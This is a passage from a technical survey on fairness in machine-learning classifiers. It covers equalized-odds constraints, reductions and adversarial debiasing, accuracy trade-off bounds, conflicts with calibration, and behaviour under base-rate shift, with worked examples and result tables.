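Each threshold makes one mistake in eight and leaves a gap of 0.5, one in the TPR and the other in the FPR. If a coin toss decides which threshold applies to each person, the expected number of mistakes is still one, but both gaps fall to 0.25. Agarwal and colleagues therefore return the classifiers from all the rounds and draw one at random for each decision. The mixture's error and violation are averages over its classifiers, which also makes the search a convex problem with a provable solution.

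In later rounds the learner also produces a threshold of 0.25, which eliminates both gaps but makes two mistakes. The best mixture within the limit uses 0.25 60% of the time and each of the other two thresholds 20% of the time. Its TPR and FPR gaps are both 0.10, and its accuracy is 80%. The best single threshold within the limit is 0.25, with an accuracy of 75%.

Getting those five points makes some decisions arbitrary. Applicants with a score of 0.45 would each have an 80% chance of being accepted, so one might be accepted and another turned away. A bank may struggle to justify this to either applicant.

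For developers who want one fixed classifier, Agarwal and colleagues propose a grid search. It trains a classifier for each of many fixed combinations of weights and keeps the one with the best balance of error and constraint violation. The grid for equalized odds has two dimensions with two groups, but it has six with four groups, and they consider a six-dimensional search too computationally demanding.

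### From training data to new data

The theory bounds how far the violation on new people from the same population can exceed the chosen limit. The excess can come from optimisation error, which shrinks as B grows, and from a sampling term for each combination of group and label. For most kinds of model, this term shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people in that combination. A small group with a low base rate has few positive examples, so it gets the weakest guarantee on its TPR, even in a large dataset.

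Agarwal and colleagues tested the reductions method with logistic regression and boosted trees on Adult, COMPAS, a law-school dataset and a Dutch census. It removed much of the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where error rose most in relative terms. Threshold adjustment reduced the gap to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more errors than the reductions method at a comparable gap. All the methods could use group membership as a feature, so threshold adjustment lacked its usual advantage of having that information. Researchers later repeated this comparison on a much larger scale.

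Large neural networks are harder to constrain because they can satisfy the limit on the training data without satisfying it on new data. *FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used the grid search to train a network on the previous section's blond-hair task from CelebA, and measured the violation as the sum of the TPR and FPR differences. In the best run with ε = 0.01, the violation was 6.7% on the training images and 20.3% on the test images. For logistic regression trained on Adult with exponentiated gradient, it was 6.8% on the training data and 6.7% on the test data.

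Their remedy requires the network to classify training examples from rare combinations of group and label by a wider margin, which reduced the test violation on CelebA to 2.8%. They chose the settings for both versions by test performance, so both figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

### The 2026 extension to several classes

The original method handles two classes. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, March 2026) extends it to any number. Its version of equalized odds requires that, among people with the same true class, each predicted class be equally common in every group. With three classes, each group has nine rates that must match those of the other groups. In each round, the learner computes a weight for each class for every person, then temporarily relabels each person with their highest-weighted class.

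The table shows their results with logistic regression, averaged over ten splits of the data. The recall gap is the largest difference between two groups in the share of a class's members that the model classifies correctly. For the last three datasets, which have two classes, the equalized-odds version is the same as the original method.

| Dataset (group) | Recall gap, unconstrained | Recall gap, constrained | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained |
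|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice (religion) | 21.7 | 15.4 | 60.6 | 60.5 |
| Crime rates (race) | 51.9 | 39.3 | 47.4 | 44.7 |
| Drug use (race) | 35.9 | 32.4 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| Law school (gender) | 10.5 | 7.8 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| Obesity (age) | 57.3 | 36.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| Parkinson's disease (age) | 35.2 | 15.6 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| Wine quality (type of wine) | 15.5 | 5.8 | 45.4 | 46.4 |
| Adult (sex) | 14.0 | 4.2 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
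| COMPAS (race) | 10.2 | 3.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| German credit (sex) | 18.1 | 13.9 | 75.2 | 74.8 |

The recall gap narrowed on all ten datasets, and accuracy never fell by more than three points, but several gaps remained far above the tolerance of 0.05. Some of the accuracy figures also come from very weak models. Always predicting the most common class would be right for 45.3% of the wines, so the unconstrained model had almost no accuracy to lose. On the German data, the recall gap varied between splits by much more than it fell.

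Boubekraoui and colleagues also let developers impose demographic parity and equalized odds together. On Adult, where base rates differ by sex, imposing both reduced the recall gap only to 11.9 points, while equalized odds alone reduced it to 4.2 and demographic parity alone widened it to 26.9.

Boosted trees gave less consistent results. On three of the seven multi-class datasets, the equalized-odds constraint changed nothing, although on the obesity data the trees still had a recall gap of 19.5 points. This is probably because the trees fitted the training labels so closely that the auditor found no violation in the training data. On the Parkinson's data, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 66.8% and the recall gap widened from 17.3 to 25.0 points.

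FairGBM applies the same idea to gradient boosting. Each round adds one tree and then updates the weights on the constraints, instead of training a complete classifier. The trees are fitted using a smooth surrogate for the error rates, but the weights are updated using the actual error rates. One boosting run therefore produces a single model to store rather than a collection of classifiers.

### Training against an adversary

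In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) proposed training the classifier together with an adversary, a second model that predicts each person's group from the classifier's score. They train the adversary to lower its loss, and the classifier to predict the outcome well while raising the adversary's loss.

Whether the method targets equalized odds depends on what the adversary receives besides the classifier's output. Of the 8,000 applicants to the bank in the first section, 75% were experienced workers, but they made up 91% of those who repaid and 69% of those who did not. Suppose a classifier labels positive all the applicants who would repay and no others. An adversary that receives only this label can predict the group better than it could without the label, because a positive label raises the probability that an applicant is an experienced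 worker from 75% to 91%. To remove that information, the classifier would have to accept both groups at the same rate, which is demographic parity.

If the adversary also receives the true outcome, it can already use the fact that 91% of the applicants who repaid were experienced workers, and the perfect classifier's label adds no information. The label from the bank's first classifier, which had unequal FPRs, does add information. Among applicants who did not repay but received a positive label, only 47% were experienced workers, compared with 69% of all applicants who did not repay. With the second classifier, which satisfied equalized odds, both figures are 69%.

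The adversary can predict group Z from the true label Y alone with a loss no lower than the entropy H(Z | Y), the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. If it also receives the score Ŷ, the lowest loss is H(Z | Ŷ, Y). The two are equal only if Ŷ and Z are independent given Y, which is the definition of equalized odds. For equal opportunity, a developer can train the adversary on actual positives only.

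Base rates affect how strongly adversarial training pushes the classifier to close a TPR gap. The adversary's loss is averaged over everyone, so a given TPR gap lowers it in proportion to the share of positives in the data. For a disease that affects 2% of patients, even a large gap barely lowers the loss, which puts little pressure on the classifier to close it. Giving positives more weight in the adversary's loss would counteract this.

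### The gradient update

Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the classifier's parameters, and let v be the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same parameters. Zhang and colleagues move the classifier's parameters in the direction opposite to

g − projᵥ(g) − αv.

The second term removes the part of the prediction step that would change the adversary's loss. The third term increases that loss, with a strength set by α.

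Take two parameters, with prediction-loss gradient g = (2, 1), adversary-loss gradient v = (1, 0) and α = 0.1. An ordinary gradient step in the direction (−2, −1) would improve the predictions but also lower the adversary's loss by 2 per unit of step size. Removing g's projection onto v leaves (0, 1), and subtracting αv gives (−0.1, 1). The parameters therefore move in the direction (0.1, −1), which lowers the prediction loss by 0.8 and raises the adversary's by 0.1 per unit of step size.

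Zhang and colleagues prove that if both models converge, the score does not improve the adversary's predictions, but the proof assumes convexity, which neural networks generally lack. In practice, they found training "hard to get right and often touchy", and poor settings quickly made it diverge. Their first models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They got better results by increasing α during training while reducing the classifier's step size.

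### The original experiment on Adult

This early test used logistic regression with a very small adversary. The base rate in the test data was 11% for women and 30% for men.

| | Women, without adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, without adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
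| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

The TPR gap fell from 8.2 points to 1.1 and the FPR gap from 6.7 to 0.5, while overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The TPR gap closed almost entirely through levelling down, as the classifier recognised 222 fewer high-earning men and only two more high-earning women. It also wrongly labelled 193 more women as high earners, so women bore most of the loss in accuracy.

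Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in either rate after training. But the test set contained only 590 high-earning women, so the data are compatible with a true TPR gap of about five points. They also report only one model with the adversary and one without, which is weak evidence for a method so sensitive to its settings. Later researchers have tried adversarial training in more demanding applications, including screening for COVID-19.

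### Choosing between a penalty, a constraint and an adversary

*BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a documentation scheme for fairness methods, separates methods that guarantee a fairness limit, which include reductions, from methods that only let the developer tune the strength of the intervention, which include penalties and adversarial training.

| | Fixed penalty | Reductions | Adversary |
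|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer sets | Penalty weight λ | Allowed violation ε | Strength α and the adversary's design |
| Control over the final gap | Indirect, through a search over λ | Direct on the training data | Indirect, through a search over α |
| Stability | Depends on λ and on batch size | Converges if the learner solves each weighted problem well | Can diverge or approach the wrong criterion |
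| Computing cost | One training run for each λ | Several training runs for each ε | One run of two models for each setting |
| Choice of model | Models that can use the penalty's derivatives | Any model that accepts weighted examples | Models trained by gradient descent |
| Output | One model | A random mixture, or one model from a grid search | One model |

The guarantee is less valuable than it sounds because the limit applies to the training data, and even a model that rejects everyone can meet it. Defrance and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners sometimes preferred a method that improved fairness without guaranteeing it, because a guarantee could interfere too much with their other goals.

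The equalized-odds constraint adds little computing time for small models. Boubekraoui and colleagues trained logistic regression on a laptop in about ten seconds with the constraint and two seconds without it. The added computing matters more for large networks, because exponentiated gradient must store every intermediate model to draw from the mixture. Deng and colleagues used the grid search on CelebA for that reason. Training with a penalty or an adversary also avoids the storage problem, and an adversary can handle a continuous attribute such as age without dividing people into groups.

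## Theory: the least accuracy that equalized odds must cost

Some models in the last two sections narrowed the equalized-odds gap without losing accuracy, while others lost about 20 percentage points. A loss can come from the training method or from the data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates these causes by estimating the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under a fairness limit, given unlimited data and computing power. Better training can bring a model closer to this maximum but not past it. Equalized odds can lower the maximum when base rates differ between groups, or when the features distinguish positives from negatives better in one group than in another.

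### When base rates differ

Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size, and a score summarises everything known about each person. In both groups, scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 1 for actual positives and mean −1 for actual negatives. The score is therefore equally informative about both groups. The groups differ only in their base rates, which are 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B.

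The most accurate rule labels a person positive when a positive outcome is more likely than a negative one. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) writes this standard rule in a form that shows where the base rate enters. In a group with base rate p, a person with features x gets a positive label if

log(density of x among positives ÷ density of x among negatives) ≥ log((1 − p) ÷ p).

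With these normal distributions, the left side is twice the score, so the threshold is half the right side. The threshold is 0 for group A and 0.693 for group B. It is higher for B because positives are rarer there, so a positive outcome becomes more likely than a negative one only at a higher score.

Equalized odds requires both groups to share one threshold here. Positives have the same score distribution in both groups, as do negatives, so a group with a higher threshold would have a lower TPR and a lower FPR. Applying the same formula to the overall base rate of 0.35 gives the best shared threshold, 0.31.

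| | Most accurate rule | Best rule with equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, A | 0 | 0.31 |
| Threshold, B | 0.693 | 0.31 |
| TPR, A | 0.841 | 0.755 |
| TPR, B | 0.621 | 0.755 |
| FPR, A | 0.159 | 0.095 |
| FPR, B | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| Accuracy, A | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Accuracy, B | 0.888 | 0.875 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.865 | 0.852 |

Equalized odds lowers accuracy by 1.2 points. With 1,000 people in each group, total mistakes rise from 271 to 295. Predictions become slightly less accurate for both groups, but the mix of mistakes also changes, so this isn't just levelling down. Group A has more missed positives and fewer false positives, and group B has the reverse.

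A score of 0.31 corresponds to a 65% chance of a positive outcome for someone in A but only a 32% chance for someone in B. The fair rule therefore rejects a person from A whose chance is 60% and accepts a person from B whose chance is 35%. Both decisions are more likely to be wrong than right, which is why the rule loses accuracy.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the general formula for such thresholds under equal opportunity. Let q be the share of the whole population that belongs to a given group and is positive. The threshold on the probability is 1/(2 − λ/q) for the group that would otherwise have the higher TPR and 1/(2 + λ/q) for the other. Here q is 0.25 for A and 0.10 for B, and λ = 0.115 reproduces the thresholds of 0.65 and 0.32. (The formula for equal opportunity works in this case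 because groups with the same score distributions cannot have equal TPRs without equal FPRs.)

Sharma and colleagues use the formula to estimate the whole trade-off curve from only predicted probabilities and group labels. On the Adult dataset, none of the fair training methods they compared beat the estimated curve. But they took the probabilities from a logistic regression, so the curve's accuracy depends on how well that model estimates them.

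The accuracy loss disappears if the base rates are equal, and it grows faster than the difference between them. It is 0.1 points with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, and 3.4 points with 0.5 and 0.05. It also falls quickly if some equalized-odds gap is acceptable. In the original example, halving the gap from 0.22 to 0.11 lowers accuracy by about 0.3 points, and closing the rest lowers it by another 0.9. The second half lowers accuracy more because a small change in a threshold does more harm the further the threshold is from its most accurate value.

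The same change looks different when measured by AUROC. Within each group, AUROC stays at 0.921 because nobody's rank within their group changes. Over both groups together, it falls from 0.933 for the true probabilities to 0.921 for the shared score, entirely because the shared score no longer ranks people higher for belonging to A.

All of these figures assume that the base rates stay at 0.5 and 0.2 after training; the next section drops that assumption.

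### When the features say more about one group

Now suppose both groups have a base rate of 0.5, but the score is less informative about group B. The means are still 1 and −1 in A, but they are 0.5 and −0.5 in B. This could happen if B's records were less complete. Wang and colleagues found that when groups differ in which values are missing, the highest accuracy achievable under fairness limits falls and existing fairness methods become much less effective.

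| | Most accurate rule | Best rule with equal opportunity | Best rule with equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, A | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| TPR, B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| FPR, A | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| FPR, B | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.691 |

Equalized odds lowers overall accuracy by 7.5 points here, even though the base rates are the same. Group A loses 15 points of accuracy and group B's error rates don't change, so the constraint is met purely by levelling down.

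The groups' ROC curves (TPR against FPR) show why. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the plot. In the first example the two curves coincide, so both groups can reach every point on the curve. In the second, A's curve lies above B's except at the two ends. B's curve gives the highest TPR that B's features allow at each FPR, so no rule can put B above it. The shared point must therefore lie on or below B's curve, and unless it is at one of the ends, A's TPR is lower than A's features allow at that FPR.

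Hardt and colleagues prove this for any number of groups. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds can only reach points that lie under every group's ROC curve, so at any FPR, its TPR can be no higher than that of the group with the lowest curve there. If two groups' curves cross, both groups can reach the crossing point with ordinary thresholds, but that point may balance false positives and false negatives poorly.

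A single threshold always puts group A on its own ROC curve, so A needs a different rule to reach a point below it. Hardt and colleagues use two thresholds and toss a coin for everyone who scores between them. In this example, the thresholds are −1.27 and 1.27, and a coin toss decides the outcome for 59% of group A. A deterministic rule could reach the same point only by accepting some people in A while rejecting others with higher scores, which is hardly less arbitrary than a coin toss. Tang and Zhang (2022) prove in *Attainability and Optimality* that a deterministic rule can satisfy equalized odds exactly only under restrictive conditions on the data. They also prove that, under mild conditions, some randomised rule satisfies it exactly and is still informative.

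Few developers would make such a trade in practice. Equal opportunity lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points in this example, since it lets the two FPRs differ. But it also widens the FPR gap from 0.15 to 0.31, because recognising more of the positives in B also produces many more false positives there. A study that reports only the TPR gap would record this as an improvement with almost no loss of accuracy.

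Collecting better data on group B can raise accuracy under equalized odds much more than changing the training method can. If new features moved B's means to 0.75 and −0.75, a classifier could satisfy equalized odds with 77.3% accuracy in both groups. With the original features, the most accurate rule reached only 76.6%, even without a fairness requirement. This supports Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's argument that equalized odds creates an incentive to gather better data.

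The two accuracy losses need different remedies, and an experiment that equalises base rates removes only one of them. If a model still loses a lot of accuracy in such an experiment, either the features are less informative about one group or the training method is causing the loss.

### An upper limit that can be estimated from data

Real data rarely come with known score distributions. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive an upper limit on accuracy from a few quantities that can be estimated. Let α be the overall base rate, β the share of people who belong to group A, and ε the largest permitted equalized-odds gap. Any classifier within that gap satisfies

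accuracy ≤ max(α, 1 − α) + min(T_A, T_B), where

T_A = min(α, 1 − α) × d_A + (1 − β) × ε,

T_B = min(α, 1 − α) × d_B + β × ε.

The term max(α, 1 − α) is the accuracy of giving everybody the more common label. The total variation distances d_A and d_B measure how well the features separate positives from negatives within each group. Each equals the largest difference between TPR and FPR that any rule could reach in that group, and ranges from 0, when the features are useless, to 1, when they allow perfect prediction. The terms with ε account for the extra accuracy that unequal treatment can bring. Each is multiplied by the size of the other group because T_A, for example, starts with the accuracy possible in A and then allows for higher accuracy in B.

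The proof is short when ε is zero and positives are the minority. Accuracy equals (1 − α) + α × TPR − (1 − α) × FPR. Since α is no larger than 1 − α, accuracy is at most (1 − α) + α × (TPR − FPR). Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so TPR − FPR cannot exceed the smaller of the two distances. The group with the less informative features therefore limits accuracy, as it did with the ROC curves.

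Zhong and Tandon estimated the limit for three datasets, with white people as one group and everybody else as the other.

| | COMPAS | Law School | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall base rate | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.245 |
| Distance in the whole population | 0.550 | 0.611 | 0.650 |
| Smaller of the two within-group distances | 0.312 | 0.422 | 0.551 |
| Upper limit without a constraint | 0.801 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
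| Upper limit with a gap of 0.05 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.909 |
| Upper limit with no gap | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.890 |

For COMPAS, the limit with no gap is 0.5575 + 0.4425 × 0.3116 = 0.695. If a gap of 0.05 is allowed, the other group's distance of 0.336 gives the smaller term, and the limit rises to 0.5575 + 0.4425 × 0.3359 + 0.3418 × 0.05 = 0.723.

Both COMPAS figures, 0.801 without equalized odds and 0.695 with it, are upper limits, and the best achievable accuracy may be well below either. The 10.6-point difference between them is therefore not a minimum loss from equalized odds. The unconstrained models in earlier sections were only about 67% accurate on COMPAS, and Boubekraoui and colleagues' constrained model lost less than one point while closing most of its recall gap. On Adult, the limit with no gap is 89.0%, which is above the 85.6% that Liu and colleagues' unconstrained network reached,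 so the limit doesn't imply that this network would have to lose any accuracy.

The first example in this section shows how loose the limit can be. Both distances are 0.683 and the overall base rate is 0.35, so the limit with no gap is 0.889. The best rule with equalized odds reaches an accuracy of 0.852, and even the most accurate unconstrained rule reaches only 0.865. The formula includes the overall base rate but not each group's base rate, so it largely leaves out the accuracy lost because the groups' base rates differ.

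The distances are uncertain too. Zhong and Tandon estimated them using small neural networks with ten units in each layer. Their method searches for the function that best separates positives from negatives, and a small network may not find it, so in principle the estimates are lower bounds on the true distances. An upper limit calculated from distances that are too small can also be too low, and a better classifier might exceed it.

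The COMPAS estimates are also hard to reconcile with one another. The distance is 0.55 in the whole population but only 0.31 and 0.34 within the two groups. Pooling the groups can increase the distance only to the extent that group membership predicts the outcome. All three estimates can be correct only if the groups' base rates differ by at least 23 percentage points. In the COMPAS records they differ by about nine, so at least one of the estimates must be well off.

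Zhong and Tandon report that the test accuracy of three fair training methods was close to but below the limit. Wang and colleagues calculated a ceiling for equalized odds in a different way and also found that good existing methods come close to it on Adult and COMPAS. That result belongs with the measured trade-off curves in a later section.

### When threshold adjustment is already optimal

Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score equals the true probability of a positive outcome given all the features and the group, no classifier with equalized odds can be more accurate than the best one obtained by adjusting thresholds on that score, randomizing decisions where necessary. Special training for equalized odds therefore cannot improve accuracy further when such a score is available.

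Suppose some other classifier satisfies equalized odds. We can replace each person's features with those of a randomly chosen person from the same group with the same true probability, then run the classifier on the replaced features. The true probability already contains all the information the features hold about the outcome, so the swap leaves each group's TPR and FPR unchanged. The new procedure therefore matches the classifier's TPR and FPR using only the probability and the group, which are the only inputs threshold adjustment needs.

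A real model's score only approximates the ideal score, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the loss from using it. Let d be the largest difference, across all thresholds, groups and labels, between the share of people above the threshold under the model's score and the share under the ideal score. The adjusted classifier's expected loss is then at most 2√2 × d above the optimum. If d is 0.01, the bound allows up to 2.8 points of extra error. Guaranteeing less than one point requires d below 0.0035, and few datasets contain enough positives from a small group to show that d is that small. The theorem therefore explains why threshold adjustment often does well, but doesn't guarantee that it will in a particular case.

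Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues show how badly it can fail when its conditions don't hold (*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, 2017). In their example, half the population has a positive outcome, and each person has two binary attributes. Group membership matches the outcome for a fraction 1 − ε of people, and an ordinary feature matches it for 1 − 2ε.

With ε = 0.1, group membership predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time and the feature does so 80% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses only group membership, because it is the better predictor whenever the two disagree. It labels everybody in one group positive and everybody in the other negative. These labels contain no information beyond the group, so a later correction can equalise the error rates only by ignoring them, which gives 50% accuracy. A classifier trained with the constraint would use the feature instead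 and satisfy equalized odds with 80% accuracy.

The failure comes from keeping only the labels. The true probabilities in this example are 0.97 and 0.69 in one group, depending on the feature, and 0.31 and 0.03 in the other. A threshold of 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second would recover the feature exactly and give the same 80%. A developer who wants to adjust a model later should therefore keep its scores.

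Scores don't help if the model couldn't use the feature. In a second version of the example, Woodworth and colleagues restrict the model to very few inputs. The trained model uses group membership and ignores the feature, so even its scores reflect only group membership, and adjusting them again produces a useless classifier. In-processing has a theoretical advantage here. Simple models, such as linear models and small trees, are the most likely to have this problem, because training must select which information they use, and the best selection for accuracy may be the wrong one for equalized odds.

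Tang and Zhang generalise the case in which only labels are available. They prove that adjusting an unconstrained classifier's labels is equivalent to training with the fairness constraint plus extra restrictions, so it can do no better than constrained training and may do worse. This does not contradict Hardt and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the full probability is available.

These theorems concern the best classifier that exists, which a training run may not find. Woodworth and colleagues also prove that finding the best fair classifier is computationally intractable in general, which is one reason developers use the surrogates and repeated reweighting described in the previous sections.

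### When the group is unknown at the moment of decision

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, work out the form of the best classifier when the group is unknown and threshold adjustment is therefore impossible. Their theorem covers any number of classes. For two classes and equalized odds, it amounts to labelling a person with features x positive if

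2 × P(Y = 1 | x) − 1 ≥ Σ λ(a,y) × P(A = a, Y = y | x) / P(A = a, Y = y),

where the sum runs over every combination of group a and label y. Without a fairness constraint, every λ is zero and the rule is to accept people whose probability is at least one half. The constraint adds a charge or a credit for each combination, in proportion to how much more common that combination is among people with features x than in the population. Some people exactly on the boundary may need a random label.

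If the classifier receives a person's group as an input, the terms for all other groups vanish and the rule becomes a separate threshold for each group. Otherwise, the rule uses the person's features as evidence of their group. Leaving race out of the inputs may satisfy a legal requirement, but the most accurate fair classifier still uses whatever the other features reveal about race, so it may treat people differently according to how strongly those features suggest it.

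Zhang, Li and their co-authors built both an in-processing and a post-processing method on this formula and proved that each approaches the best trade-off as the amount of data grows. Theory therefore gives no reason to expect a lasting advantage for either method when there is enough data and the model is flexible. Using both together usually gave results between those of each method alone.

### Predictive values and calibration

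Besides reducing accuracy, equalized odds can widen the difference in predictive value between groups. Under the most accurate rule in the first example, 84% of the people labelled positive in group A are truly positive, compared with 77% in group B. With the shared threshold of 0.31, which equalizes the error rates, the figures are 89% and 66%, so the difference roughly triples, from 7 to 23 percentage points.

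Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, restate a formula from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that explains this. If PPV is a group's predictive value, the rearranged formula is

PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR.

Equalized odds makes the last ratio the same in every group, here about 7.9, so any difference between groups in the odds that a positive label is correct comes from the factor p / (1 − p). This factor is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the odds are four times as high in A. The odds in the two groups can be equal only if the base rates are equal or if there are no false positives.

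How much this matters depends on how far apart the base rates are. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the predictive values would be 86% and 80%. Dai and Xiao cite tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers found many models that satisfied several conflicting criteria at once with only small violations. This is encouraging for groups with similar base rates, but according to the formula, coming close is much harder when one group's rate is several times the other's.

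Calibration by group conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a proof that takes only a few lines. Suppose a score is calibrated in both groups and has the same distribution among positives in both, and likewise among negatives. Let m₁ be the average score of positives and m₀ that of negatives. A calibrated score must average out to the base rate, so in each group

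p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves the difference in base rates on the left and the same difference times (m₁ − m₀) on the right. If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1, so the predictor must be perfect, scoring every positive 1 and every negative 0. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the same result for a weaker requirement called sufficiency, under which a given score must correspond to the same share of positives in every group, whatever that share is, so relabelling the scores can't resolve the conflict.

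Relaxing either calibration or equalized odds helps only a little. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, keep calibration and require only one kind of error rate to be equal across groups, such as the false negative rate measured on scores. They prove that the best solution, where one exists, is to replace the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-served group with that group's base rate. This discards the model's information about those people, which Pleiss and colleagues consider unsatisfactory. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, constrain decisions rather than scores. They require equal predictive values across groups for both positive and negative labels, and provide an algorithm that finds the classifier closest to equalized odds among those that meet this requirement.

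The calibration theorem applies to scores, but a decision can satisfy equalized odds even when the score behind it does not. In the first example, a hospital could keep the calibrated probabilities and apply thresholds of 0.65 in group A and 0.32 in group B. Doctors would still see accurate probabilities, and the decisions would have equal error rates across the groups. A penalty or an adversary that acts on the scores removes this option, because it pushes the scores towards equal distributions and so away from calibration. When users read the probability as well as the decision, this is a disadvantage of in-processing that threshold adjustment avoids.

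## Theory: what happens when base rates change after training

Base rates can change after a developer has trained a model, and by more in one group than in another. Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, give an example from COMPAS. Among white defendants, 33% of those screened in 2013 reoffended, compared with 64% of those screened in 2014. Among Black defendants, the share rose from 49% to 71%. (So large a jump in one year probably has more to do with which records entered the dataset than with reoffending.)

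### Error rates stay the same under prevalence shift

Asiaee and Aryan prove that each group's TPR and FPR stay exactly as they were under prevalence shift. Let h(x, a) be the probability that the classifier gives a positive label to a person in group a with features x. For an ordinary classifier this is 0 or 1. Then

P_new(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Σ h(x, a) × P_new(x | y, a)

= Σ h(x, a) × P_old(x | y, a) = P_old(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a),

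where the sums run over all possible features. The second step uses the assumption that P(X | Y, A) stays fixed, and the base rate appears nowhere. If a group has twice as many sick patients as before and they resemble the earlier ones, the model recognises the same share of them.

A classifier that satisfies equalized odds at training therefore satisfies it at any other base rates. The proof applies to any fixed classifier, however it was trained, so a model with a ten-point TPR gap also keeps that gap. Chen, Raab and colleagues noted this result in passing before the 2026 paper, in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022).

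The rates a hospital measures will still vary by chance. Suppose a group of 1,000 patients has a true TPR of 0.755. If its base rate falls from 20% to 2%, the number of positives falls from 200 to 20, and the standard error of the measured TPR rises from 3 percentage points to 10. The hospital could then measure a large gap between groups even though the model's true rates for each group haven't changed.

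### Acceptance rates and predictive values drift

A group's acceptance rate and predictive value both depend on its base rate p. With fixed error rates, the acceptance rate changes by

new acceptance rate − old acceptance rate = (p_new − p_old) × (TPR − FPR),

and the predictive value (PPV) is

PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

With a TPR of 0.755 and an FPR of 0.095, each ten-point rise in the base rate adds 6.6 points to the acceptance rate. The positive predictive value rises more when the base rate is low. It increases from 29% to 47% as the base rate goes from 5% to 10%, but only from 89% to 91% as the base rate goes from 50% to 55%.

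Demographic parity is therefore fragile. A classifier with equal acceptance rates keeps them only if the change in base rate times (TPR − FPR) is the same in both groups. Apart from coincidences, that happens only if the classifier is useless or the base rates don't change. (Asiaee and Aryan remark that an equal proportional change in both base rates is also enough, but this is true only if the groups' FPRs are equal.)

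The acceptance formula also works in reverse. Biswas and Mukherjee describe a standard estimator,

p = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which lets a hospital estimate a group's new base rate before it has any new diagnoses. If the classifier above used to label 22.7% of a group positive and now labels 42.5% positive, the group's base rate has risen from about 0.2 to 0.5. Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to calculate the model's new accuracy without new labels. Both calculations depend on the assumption of prevalence shift, and neither can reveal that it has failed.

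### Tests on resampled data

Asiaee and Aryan checked the theorem on synthetic data with two groups and two features. The groups' base rates were 0.3 and 0.5 in training, and the test pairs ranged from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1. The equalized-odds gap, here the TPR difference plus the FPR difference, stayed near 0.03 at every shift. The difference in acceptance rates ranged from almost zero, when the two base rates matched, to more than 0.2.

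Resampling the Adult records within each combination of sex and income changed the base rates but not P(X | Y, A). An unadjusted model's acceptance rates for the two sexes differed by 14.9 percentage points when the base rates were 0.20 and 0.25, and by 21.6 points when they were 0.08 and 0.45. With equal error rates, the first gap could have been at most 5 points, so the model's error rates must also have differed between the sexes.

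Both datasets satisfied the assumption by construction, so the results confirm the algebra but are not evidence that real changes in prevalence leave the features of positives and negatives unchanged.

### How a cost at training can become a gain

In the previous section's first example, groups A and B had equally informative, normally distributed scores and base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. The most accurate rule used thresholds of 0 for A and 0.693 for B, and the best rule with equalized odds used 0.31 for both. Now suppose the base rates change to 0.2 in A and 0.5 in B, while both rules keep their thresholds.

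| | Most accurate rule at training | Best rule with equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy before the swap | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| Overall accuracy after the swap | 0.815 | 0.852 |
| Accuracy in A after the swap | 0.841 | 0.875 |
| Accuracy in B after the swap | 0.788 | 0.830 |
| TPR gap, before and after | 0.22 | 0 |
| AUROC over both groups before the swap | 0.933 | 0.921 |
| AUROC over both groups after the swap | 0.883 | 0.921 |

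(The AUROC rows compare the scores behind the rules, which are the true probabilities at training and the shared score.)

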